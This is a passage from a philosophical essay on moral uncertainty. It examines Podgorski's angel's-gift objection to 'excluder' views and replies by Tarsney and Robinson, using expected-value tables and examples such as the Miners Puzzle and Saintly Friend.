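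Some excluders may not accept that requirement, since they think moral truths can bind people who have no way of identifying them. But they have another reason to reject the rule, because Huck's expectation that the townspeople will suffer is a descriptive credence, and excluders agree that such credences matter. Weatherson condemns Carla for adding something to her cake that might be arsenic, so he can hardly approve of Huck ignoring a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

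The same fault appears when nothing moral is at stake. Suppose Podgorski wants to return Ulrikke's umbrella, has time to look in only one place, and is sure that she is with the communists if she isn't at the shelter. On the earlier figures, his credence that she is at the shelter is 0.45, so he should try the communists. But if relieving poverty is the worthiest cause, the truth-conditionalized rule uses his credence conditional on that theory, which is 0.8. The rule then implies that he should go to the shelter, where he thinks he is less likely to find her.

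### Denying that the doubt is rational

Other excluders might say that Heloise should never have been unsure about the two theories. This defence assumes that what people subjectively ought to do depends on the credences that are rational for them, whatever credences they actually have. It also assumes that it is never rational to be uncertain about whether a normative theory is true, a claim Podgorski calls Normative Omniscience. If both claims are true, Heloise is rationally required to be certain of Theory A, and therefore certain that the angel's box contains an azzip, so she should open it.

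This gives the same verdicts as truth-conditionalizing but makes better sense of them. Huck should still agree to steal the book, but we can now explain how he might come to agree. He would first correct his mistake about property rights and then expect the book to please Tom.

Podgorski tentatively attributes the view to Hedden and to Ralph Wedgwood. Hedden argues that normative facts are in principle accessible, whereas descriptive facts may not be. But it can be rational to doubt a fact that is accessible in principle. For example, a person can sensibly be unsure of the answer to a long sum they haven't had time to check.

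Moral theory is also much harder than arithmetic. Podgorski points out that finding the moral truth probably requires roughly accurate intuitions, which some rational people may lack, and that everyone's intuitions conflict to some extent. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli likewise thinks that many of us are justifiably uncertain about self-defence, partiality and distributive justice.

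The best-known arguments for similar claims don't establish Normative Omniscience. Michael Titelbaum defends a "fixed-point thesis", on which it is irrational to have false beliefs about what rationality requires. He calls the thesis "surprising – if not downright incredible", yet it is too weak for excluders in two ways. It covers beliefs about rationality, while Heloise's doubts are about value. It also forbids only false beliefs, and Heloise doesn't believe either theory. Titelbaum's argument relies on a principle against akrasia, which here means holding a belief while thinking it irrational to do so. Podgorski sees no obvious counterpart of that principle for credences, so the argument can't easily be extended to uncertainty.

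Harman argues that people cannot be justified in believing false moral views, or in being certain of them, unless they rely on testimony. She thinks such beliefs must rest on fallacious reasoning. Podgorski replies that having misleading intuitions is not like committing a logical fallacy. In any case, Harman's claims don't apply to Heloise, who may have formed her credences on testimony and who has no false moral belief.

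Excluders also need the first claim to hold for every interesting subjective ought, which is harder to accept the more knowledge rationality demands. If being rational requires knowing the whole truth about ethics, hardly anyone is rational, and we have even more need for a sense of "ought" that applies to people as they are.

In *Rational Moral Ignorance*, Zach Barnett (2021) shows that an excluder can do without Normative Omniscience. He assumes that people can rationally hold false moral beliefs. In his main example, adapted from Weatherson, Frances trusts several insightful Kantian philosophers and comes to believe that lying is always wrong. A would-be murderer then arrives, and she can save her friend only by lying. Barnett argues that she should lie, even though she rationally believes that lying is wrong.

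Barnett asks which norm best matches what a good person would do, and which norm people can follow. He first argues that virtues such as courage and generosity don't depend on moral beliefs. Allie, who is terrified of public speaking, tells a large audience a painful personal story to help others. She acts courageously, although she rationally believes that telling the story is immodest and wrong. Barnett also argues that norms of rational belief can be just as hard to follow as moral ones. The includers' norm may therefore not be easier to follow, even though it asks people only to act on the moral beliefs that are rational for them.

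Barnett's example is Emily, whose professors all tell her that nobody should be confident of a mathematical claim without being able to prove it. She rationally believes them. She can't prove Pythagoras' theorem, but Barnett thinks she should stay confident of it because her aim should be to believe what is true. Emily therefore has a rational but false belief about rationality, which is impossible according to Titelbaum's fixed-point thesis. Barnett describes their disagreement as a stalemate, since Titelbaum starts from the premise that akrasia is irrational and Barnett starts from the premise that the fixed-point thesis is false.

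Barnett's arguments help excluders with Frances more than with Heloise. Frances's moral belief is false, and her kindness inclines her to act against it. Heloise is right that the angel's gift is good, and it is hard to think of a virtue that would make her leave the box shut. Followability doesn't decide between the easy answer and MEV either. Heloise can easily follow the first, but she can also follow MEV, because both of her theories give opening the box an expected value of −0.5.

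### The same problem one level up

The complaint against excluders is that they can require Heloise to act against something she knows. But includers need a rule for handling moral doubt, and people can doubt that rule or even be sure it is wrong. If the rule still applies to them, includers seem to treat beliefs about rationality as excluders treat beliefs about morality.

Tarsney considers this worry about his own view, "enkratic externalism". Roughly, according to the enkratic principle, rational people do what they believe they ought to do. Tarsney extends the principle to cases of uncertainty and takes it to require maximizing expected choiceworthiness. What this rule requires of a person depends on their doubts about what they have objective reason to do, but the rule applies to them whatever they believe about the rule itself. He thinks being rational consists in responding well to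 one's beliefs about one's objective reasons. A belief that an option is irrational is not, in itself, a belief about those reasons.

Tarsney's main objection to excluders is that their view can require people to choose an option they are certain is worse than another. If the certainty is mistaken, excluders can say that it was irrational. Podgorski's case is more powerful because the agent's certainty is correct. Tarsney restates the case without the angel or the creatures, as a choice between a safe option worth 0 and an uncertain one worth 1 whichever theory is true. He calls the resulting objection "all but decisive", though Robinson disagrees.

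Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gets the case right, since an option worth 1 in every possibility has an expected choiceworthiness of 1. Tarsney is inclined to prefer a rule based on stochastic dominance. This rule forbids an option if some alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach at least one. It also forbids the safe option, which is certain to be worth less than 1, because the uncertain option is worth 1 in every possibility.

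Tarsney gives three reasons why no equally strong objection applies to his own view. The first is that no consistent rule of rationality can require people to do what they are *correctly* certain is irrational. If they are correct, the option is irrational, so the true rule doesn't require it. This is sound, but excluders can use the same defence. If MEV were the true account of the subjective ought, Heloise could not be correctly certain that she subjectively ought to open the angel's gift. Yet MEV would still conflict with her correct certainty about which option is better, and Tarsney's rule never conflicts with that kind of certainty.

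People can also be falsely certain that an option is irrational. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which X is better than Y by 1, and 0.4 in a theory on which Y is better than X by 100. She is certain that she should follow her favourite theory, so she thinks it would be irrational to choose Y. But Y has an expected advantage of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 1 = 39.4, so Tarsney's rule requires her to choose Y. He thinks this is unproblematic, because she need not see the supposed irrationality of Y as a reason against it. If she does, that is a belief about her objective reasons, and it is included in the expected value calculation. If she were sure that being irrational made an option worse by 50, X would have an expected advantage of 10.6.

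This second reason depends on giving beliefs about objective reasons a special role, which an excluder like Weatherson would dispute. He could say that Heloise's belief that the gift is good is not in itself a belief that it will make anyone happier, so it need not count in favour of opening the box. Tarsney therefore needs to answer the charge of fetishism, and the versions of Heloise's case about fairness and cruelty provide most of the answer.

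Finally, Tarsney doubts that anyone could construct a true analogue of Podgorski's case. Heloise can't tell which option is better according to a given theory, because she doesn't know what is in the box. A true analogue would need someone who can't tell which option a given rule of rationality requires. Tarsney suggests that this may be impossible if such rules depend only on explicit beliefs, or on other mental states that a person has perfect access to. That assumption is more plausible for ideal reasoners than for ordinary people, who can misjudge their own credences and miscalculate.

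Dropping the assumption still doesn't produce a counterexample. Suppose Heloise can't do the sum, and an honest angel who understands rationality perfectly tells her which of two boxes it would be rational to open. If Tarsney's rule is true, the angel will name the box with the higher expected choiceworthiness, which is the one the rule requires her to open.

Heloise's beliefs about the facts might also depend on her beliefs about rationality, for example if she were predicting what a perfectly rational friend would do. But this dependence differs from the one that defeated MITE, because MITE did not account for how the facts were related to the theories that supplied the values. On Tarsney's view, rules of rationality do not supply the values. If Heloise calculated an option's expected choiceworthiness conditional on each rule and averaged the results by her credence in the rules, she would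 get the same total as before.

Excluders can still ask why the one norm that binds everyone should concern rationality and not morality. Tarsney's answer rests on his account of rationality, which they may reject. But they have not found a case in which his rule requires someone to choose an option she knows is worse.

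## Robinson's reply: what it means for uncertainty to be relevant

The defences so far all treat the contents of the box as settling Heloise's choice, but Robinson thinks excluders can ignore the contents. In a paper that *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly* published online in 2021, she concludes that dependence doesn't make the excluders' view incoherent. She doesn't argue that the view is right. Much of her argument concerns what it means for a kind of uncertainty to be relevant to what someone ought to do.

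### Trusting the angel

The two gifts differ only in who brings them and what the visitor says, and Heloise trusts both visitors completely. Whether a visitor is trustworthy looks like a descriptive matter. Robinson therefore suggests that excluders represent the choice like this:

| | Visitor is trustworthy (credence 1) | Visitor isn't trustworthy (credence 0) | Expected value of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
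| Angel's gift | +1 | ? | +1 |
| Devil's gift | −2 | ? | −2 |

The unknown values don't matter because Heloise gives those possibilities no credence. MEV now seems to support the easy answer, and neither the creatures nor the theories of value appear in the table.

An obvious objection is that an act's expected value shouldn't depend on how someone draws the table. Podgorski's arithmetic is correct when he gets −0.5 for both gifts, but Robinson replies that he left out important descriptive information, namely what the visitors said and that they are honest. She supports this with two cases that involve no normative uncertainty.

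In Friend's Pie, a friend offers you a pie from a new bakery. Nine times out of ten, she gives you something you would enjoy. In Enemy's Pie, the offer comes from an enemy who, nine times out of ten, gives you something you would hate. You can see that the pie is either an azzi pie or a buzzi pie. One kind contains stew, worth +1, and the other contains exploding ink, worth −2. Under the bakery's Rule A, the name that comes first in the alphabet belongs to the stew pie, and under Rule B it belongs to the ink pie. Your credence in each rule is 0.5.

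| | Rule A, azzi | Rule A, buzzi | Rule B, azzi | Rule B, buzzi | Expected value of eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of eating | +1 | −2 | −2 | +1 | |
| Credence, friend's pie | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.7 |
| Credence, enemy's pie | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −1.7 |

We could get the same totals by asking only whether the giver is being nice. The friend's offer would come to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. But if we valued an azzi pie at +1 and a buzzi pie at −2 and gave each a credence of 0.5, both offers would come to −0.5. That would clearly be a mistake, and Robinson thinks Podgorski's calculation for MEV contains the same one.

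### Where the pies and the presents differ

Robinson doesn't test the parallel against Podgorski's definition of MEV, but the test is short. On that definition, the true theory supplies the value of every outcome, including outcomes that Heloise expects only if some other theory is true. Adding the angel's honesty to each possibility therefore changes nothing:

| Possibility | Credence | Value under MEV | Value needed to reach +1 |
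|---|---|---|---|
| The angel is honest, A is true, azzip in the box | 0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| The angel is honest, B is true, buzzip in the box | 0.5 | −2 | +1 |
| Expected value | | −0.5 | +1 |

The pie case differs from the buzzip case because the bakery's rule is an ordinary fact that affects what is inside the pies. If the bakery follows Rule B, a buzzi pie contains stew and is worth +1, so the crude calculation is wrong to give it the same value under both rules. If Theory B were true, however, the buzzip and everything it did would be the same. Only the standard for judging its release would differ, and MEV always uses the standard of the true theory, which is A.

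If an excluder defends the +1 as the value of what the box actually contains, their rule relies on a fact Heloise doesn't know, as the objective ought does. Robinson says instead that Heloise can know the objective value of opening the box without knowing which theory is true. That is correct, but she would then know that opening it would be good, and if this knowledge affects what she ought to do, the calculation again includes her beliefs about value.

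A similar difficulty affects Robinson's answer to an objection from a reviewer. Suppose Heloise replaces Theory A in her beliefs with Theory C, on which azzips are twice as good. The value of opening the angel's gift in the trust table would rise, so that table depends on her normative beliefs. Robinson answers that the values in Podgorski's table for MEV would change too. But on his definition they wouldn't, because as long as Theory A is true, releasing an azzip is worth +1 whatever Heloise believes.

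### What counts as relevant

Robinson considers the complaint that talking about the angel's trustworthiness is a roundabout way of talking about whether the gift is good. She grants that the angel's honesty and what it says together imply a normative fact. But she thinks that whether this makes normative *uncertainty* relevant depends on what "relevant" means.

In the weakest sense, a kind of uncertainty is relevant to a theory if having it can change what the theory says a person ought to do. Robinson concedes that if excluders have to deny this "weak relevance", Podgorski's argument succeeds and they can't use the trust table. She thinks most of them should define their view differently, because weak relevance would make uncertainty matter even to the objective ought. Suppose someone would do the most good by becoming an investment banker and giving the money away. If she were full of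 doubts about her aims, the job would make her depressed and she would do little good, so her doubts would change what she objectively ought to do. Normative doubts can have similar effects, since a book on ethics may be worth more to a reader who is unsure about the subject. Tarsney also allows that uncertainty can be an objective reason to look for information.

These examples are a good reason to reject weak relevance as the dividing line, but they don't explain away Heloise's case. The banker's doubts affect what would happen if she took the job, whereas Heloise's doubts about A and B don't affect what would happen if she opened the box, so the −0.5 doesn't come from any such effect.

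On Robinson's stricter account, a state of uncertainty is relevant to a theory of the subjective ought if it at least partly determines what you ought to do according to that theory (the positive condition) and can't prevent you from knowing what that is (the negative condition). She illustrates these conditions with a version of Parfit's Miners Puzzle. Ten miners are trapped by floodwater, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and you have a credence of 0.5 in each. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither kills one. You also know that one shaft is older, but can't remember which.

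The expected number saved is 5 if you block either shaft and 9 if you block neither, so MEV recommends blocking neither. Your uncertainty about where the miners are is relevant to MEV because it helps determine this recommendation and doesn't stop you from working it out. It isn't relevant to the objective rule "save the most lives", since it prevents you from knowing which shaft that rule requires you to block. The age of the shafts is irrelevant to both rules.

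Robinson initially reads the positive condition counterfactually. On this reading, a state of uncertainty meets the condition if redistributing your credences would change what you ought to do. For example, if you became certain that the miners were in shaft A, MEV would require you to block it.

### Three stronger arguments against excluders

Robinson uses this account to build three arguments that she thinks are more threatening than Podgorski's. The arguments about Tia and Zoe are meant to show that excluders' own theories make normative uncertainty relevant. The argument about Sophie is meant to show that those theories do not make a kind of descriptive uncertainty relevant. Either result would contradict the excluders' view.

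**Identity dependence.** Tia must decide whether to let doctors inject her child with a serum that will double the child's IQ. Theory A permits this and Theory B forbids it, and she is unsure which is true. She also believes that a newly built superintelligent AI knows everything and answers every question truthfully, but she can't consult it. We can say that Tia doesn't know which theory is true, or that she doesn't know which theory the AI would say is true. Both express the same doubt, though the second is worded as doubt about a descriptive fact. Robinson calls this identity dependence. Examples are easy to produce, because we can always replace "this moral claim is true" with something like "this moral claim is in the book that contains only truths".

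Excluders seem to face a contradiction. On their view, Tia's doubt shouldn't matter if it is about theories, but it should if it is about the AI's answer, and then she ought to allow the injection if she is confident enough that the AI would name Theory A. Yet both descriptions fit the same case, and how we describe it shouldn't change what she ought to do.

This argument has the same weakness as the trust table. In it, the injection counts as good if the AI would name Theory A and bad if it would name Theory B, so the values come from whichever theory is assumed to be true. Under MEV, they all come from the theory that is actually true. If A is true, the injection is good whatever Tia expects the AI to answer. Excluders who keep Podgorski's definition can therefore answer the argument about Tia quickly, but then they can't use the trust table for Heloise.

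Podgorski describes **evidential dependence**. Robinson thinks Heloise is a poor example for this argument because changing her credences about the creatures wouldn't change what she ought to do. That is true on the easy answer but not under MEV, which recommends opening the angel's gift once her credence in Theory A is above 2/3.

Her example, Saintly Friend, adapts Podgorski's story about Ulrikke. A messenger has to deliver something urgent to Zoe, who, like Ulrikke, chooses a cause to spend her Saturdays on. If Theory A is true, relieving poverty is the worthiest cause, and Zoe is probably at a homeless shelter. If Theory B is true, building relationships is the worthiest cause, and she is probably helping her new neighbours move in. The two places are in opposite directions, and the messenger has time to reach only one.

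Suppose, as with Ulrikke, that the chance of finding Zoe at the shelter is 0.8 if Theory A is true and 0.1 if Theory B is. A messenger with a credence of 0.3 in A has a credence of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 that she is at the shelter, and should go to the neighbours'. If the messenger's credence in A were 0.7, the credence that she is at the shelter would be 0.59, and the messenger should go there. More confidence in Theory A favours the shelter. (Robinson writes "Theory B" in one sentence, which is a slip.) The messenger's moral credences are therefore counterfactually relevant even under MEV.

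Unlike Tia's case, this one doesn't depend on whose values we use, because delivering the message is equally important on both theories. If excluders must deny counterfactual relevance, this case is a problem for them.

**Higher-order dependence.** The last argument develops a case from MacAskill and Ord's *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2020). Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat an animal if it is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether her doubt is empirical, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. MacAskill and Ord point out that if the two kinds of doubt should be treated differently, Sophie's decision could depend on which kind she has. She might then have reason to spend a great deal on finding out, which they think is bizarre.

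Robinson doesn't find this decisive, because includers must also accept that people should sometimes spend resources on learning about their own uncertainty, for example on working out their exact credences. She adds that excluders can deny that Sophie should investigate, because learning what kind of doubt she has wouldn't tell her what to do. That is true only if Sophie learns that her doubt is moral, since she would still need to know the moral truth. If she learned that it was empirical, she could calculate the expected value and decide.

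The stronger version is meant to show that excluders can't take account of Sophie's doubt about her own doubt. Suppose that eating a chicken is worth −10 if chickens are persons and +2 if they aren't, and that her credence in each is 0.5. Suppose also that chickens aren't in fact persons. Her credence is 0.25 that her doubt is descriptive and 0.75 that it is normative. If it is descriptive, the expected value of eating is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 2 = −4. If it is normative, excluders use the truth about whether chickens are persons, so the value is +2.

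Robinson combines these with a rule suggested by an example of Shelly Kagan's. Someone has calculated the expected values of three options but remembers only that one of the first two scored 20 and the other 2, while the third scored 18. He should choose the third, because each of the others averages 11. Applied to Sophie, the same method gives 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5, so she should eat the chicken. But she can't do this calculation, since she doesn't know that chickens aren't persons. If chickens were persons, the calculation would give −8.5. Her uncertainty about her own state of mind seems descriptive, yet the rule can't make it relevant in the way excluders say descriptive uncertainty is.

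### Two changes of definition

Robinson thinks excluders can escape all three arguments by changing two definitions. The first change classifies a doubt by its source. On her "splitting definitions", you are normatively uncertain about something when your uncertainty is or results from uncertainty about a fundamental normative fact. Otherwise you are descriptively uncertain. For example, if you hesitate to lie, your doubt is descriptive when it comes from thinking you may not be able to lie convincingly, and normative when it comes from thinking lying may be intrinsically wrong.

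Robinson counts a doubt as normative if it would survive learning all the descriptive facts, except those a person would become certain of just by learning the normative ones. Without this exception, the descriptive facts would include what the AI would say, so Tia would count as having no normative doubt at all. With it, her doubt is normative, and excluders can ignore it however we describe it. The messenger's doubt about where to go is still descriptive, because knowing the true theory wouldn't settle where Zoe is.

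The definitions also block the argument about Sophie. If her doubt about chickens is in fact normative, so is her doubt about what kind of doubt it is, and excluders needn't treat this second doubt as relevant. If her doubt about chickens is descriptive, Robinson offers a modified rule that values eating at −4 on either hypothesis about which kind it is, so the total is 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × (−4) = −4. This is consistent, but Sophie's credences of 0.25 and 0.75 no longer affect the result. Two people with the same credences could also get opposite advice, depending on the source of their doubt, which neither can identify. Excluders could say more simply that uncertainty about one's own uncertainty never matters. Robinson expects many of them to be happy with that, though she thinks they needn't go so far.

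She also thinks the splitting definitions are easy to defend, because the standard examples on both sides already involve doubt about fundamental normative facts. But the definitions have a problem that Robinson doesn't discuss. Suppose that Zoe never misjudges a cause, and that the messenger has a credence of 0.9 in Theory B and so is 90 per cent sure that Zoe is with her neighbours. The doubt about where Zoe is comes entirely from doubt about the theories, so it counts as normative. In Tia's and Sophie's cases, excluders ignore a normative doubt and go by the truth. If they do the same here, the messenger should go to the shelter, because Theory A is true. Podgorski found the same fault in truth-conditionalizing, which implied that Huck should steal the book. If Zoe had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of misjudging, the doubt would be descriptive again and the messenger should go to the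 neighbours'. It is hard to believe that so small a chance could change where the messenger should go.

If the angel is infallible, Heloise's doubt about the creature is also normative on these definitions. Excluders could then go by the truth and reach the easy answer without the trust table. But if the angel were very slightly fallible, her doubt would be descriptive, and MEV would again value opening the gift at −0.5.

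Robinson's second change redefines "relevant" to block the argument from Saintly Friend. She proposes that a state of uncertainty meets the positive condition only if the best procedure for working out what a theory requires uses it, which she calls procedural relevance. The messenger needs a credence about where Zoe is to apply MEV, but the procedure doesn't use any information about where that credence came from. The messenger's moral doubts are therefore counterfactually relevant but not procedurally relevant. Robinson adds that once the messenger knows where Zoe is, learning which theory is true gives no further information about where to go.

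Excluders need both changes. The splitting definitions don't help with Saintly Friend, because the messenger's moral credences still affect where the messenger should go. Procedural relevance doesn't help with Tia if the procedure uses her credence about the AI's answer, because that credence is just another form of her moral doubt.

Robinson admits that procedural relevance looks like a concession, because excluders have to accept that normative uncertainty sometimes affects what people ought to do, but the concession seems small. Harman had already allowed that moral credences can support beliefs about non-moral facts, and the messenger isn't hedging between moral theories by going where Zoe is likely to be. The messenger also doesn't have to compare amounts of value across theories or care about rightness as such. Excluders' main objections to includers concern people who use their moral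 credences directly in deciding what to do, and excluders can accept procedural relevance while still rejecting that direct use.

But this doesn't solve the problem in the trust table. MEV still values opening the angel's gift at −0.5. A procedure could assign +1 because Heloise knows the gift is good, but it would then be relying on her beliefs about value. Robinson makes a good case that excluders can accept dependence without contradicting themselves, but they may still have to tell Heloise not to open the angel's gift.

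Later work has added little to this defence. Tarsney notes that Robinson disagrees with him about the force of Podgorski's objection, but he doesn't answer her argument. Côté (2023) attacks includers on other grounds in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*. He argues that expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, and that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty has pathological results. That would threaten both the original rule and Podgorski's repaired one, but it wouldn't give excluders a better answer about the angel's gift.
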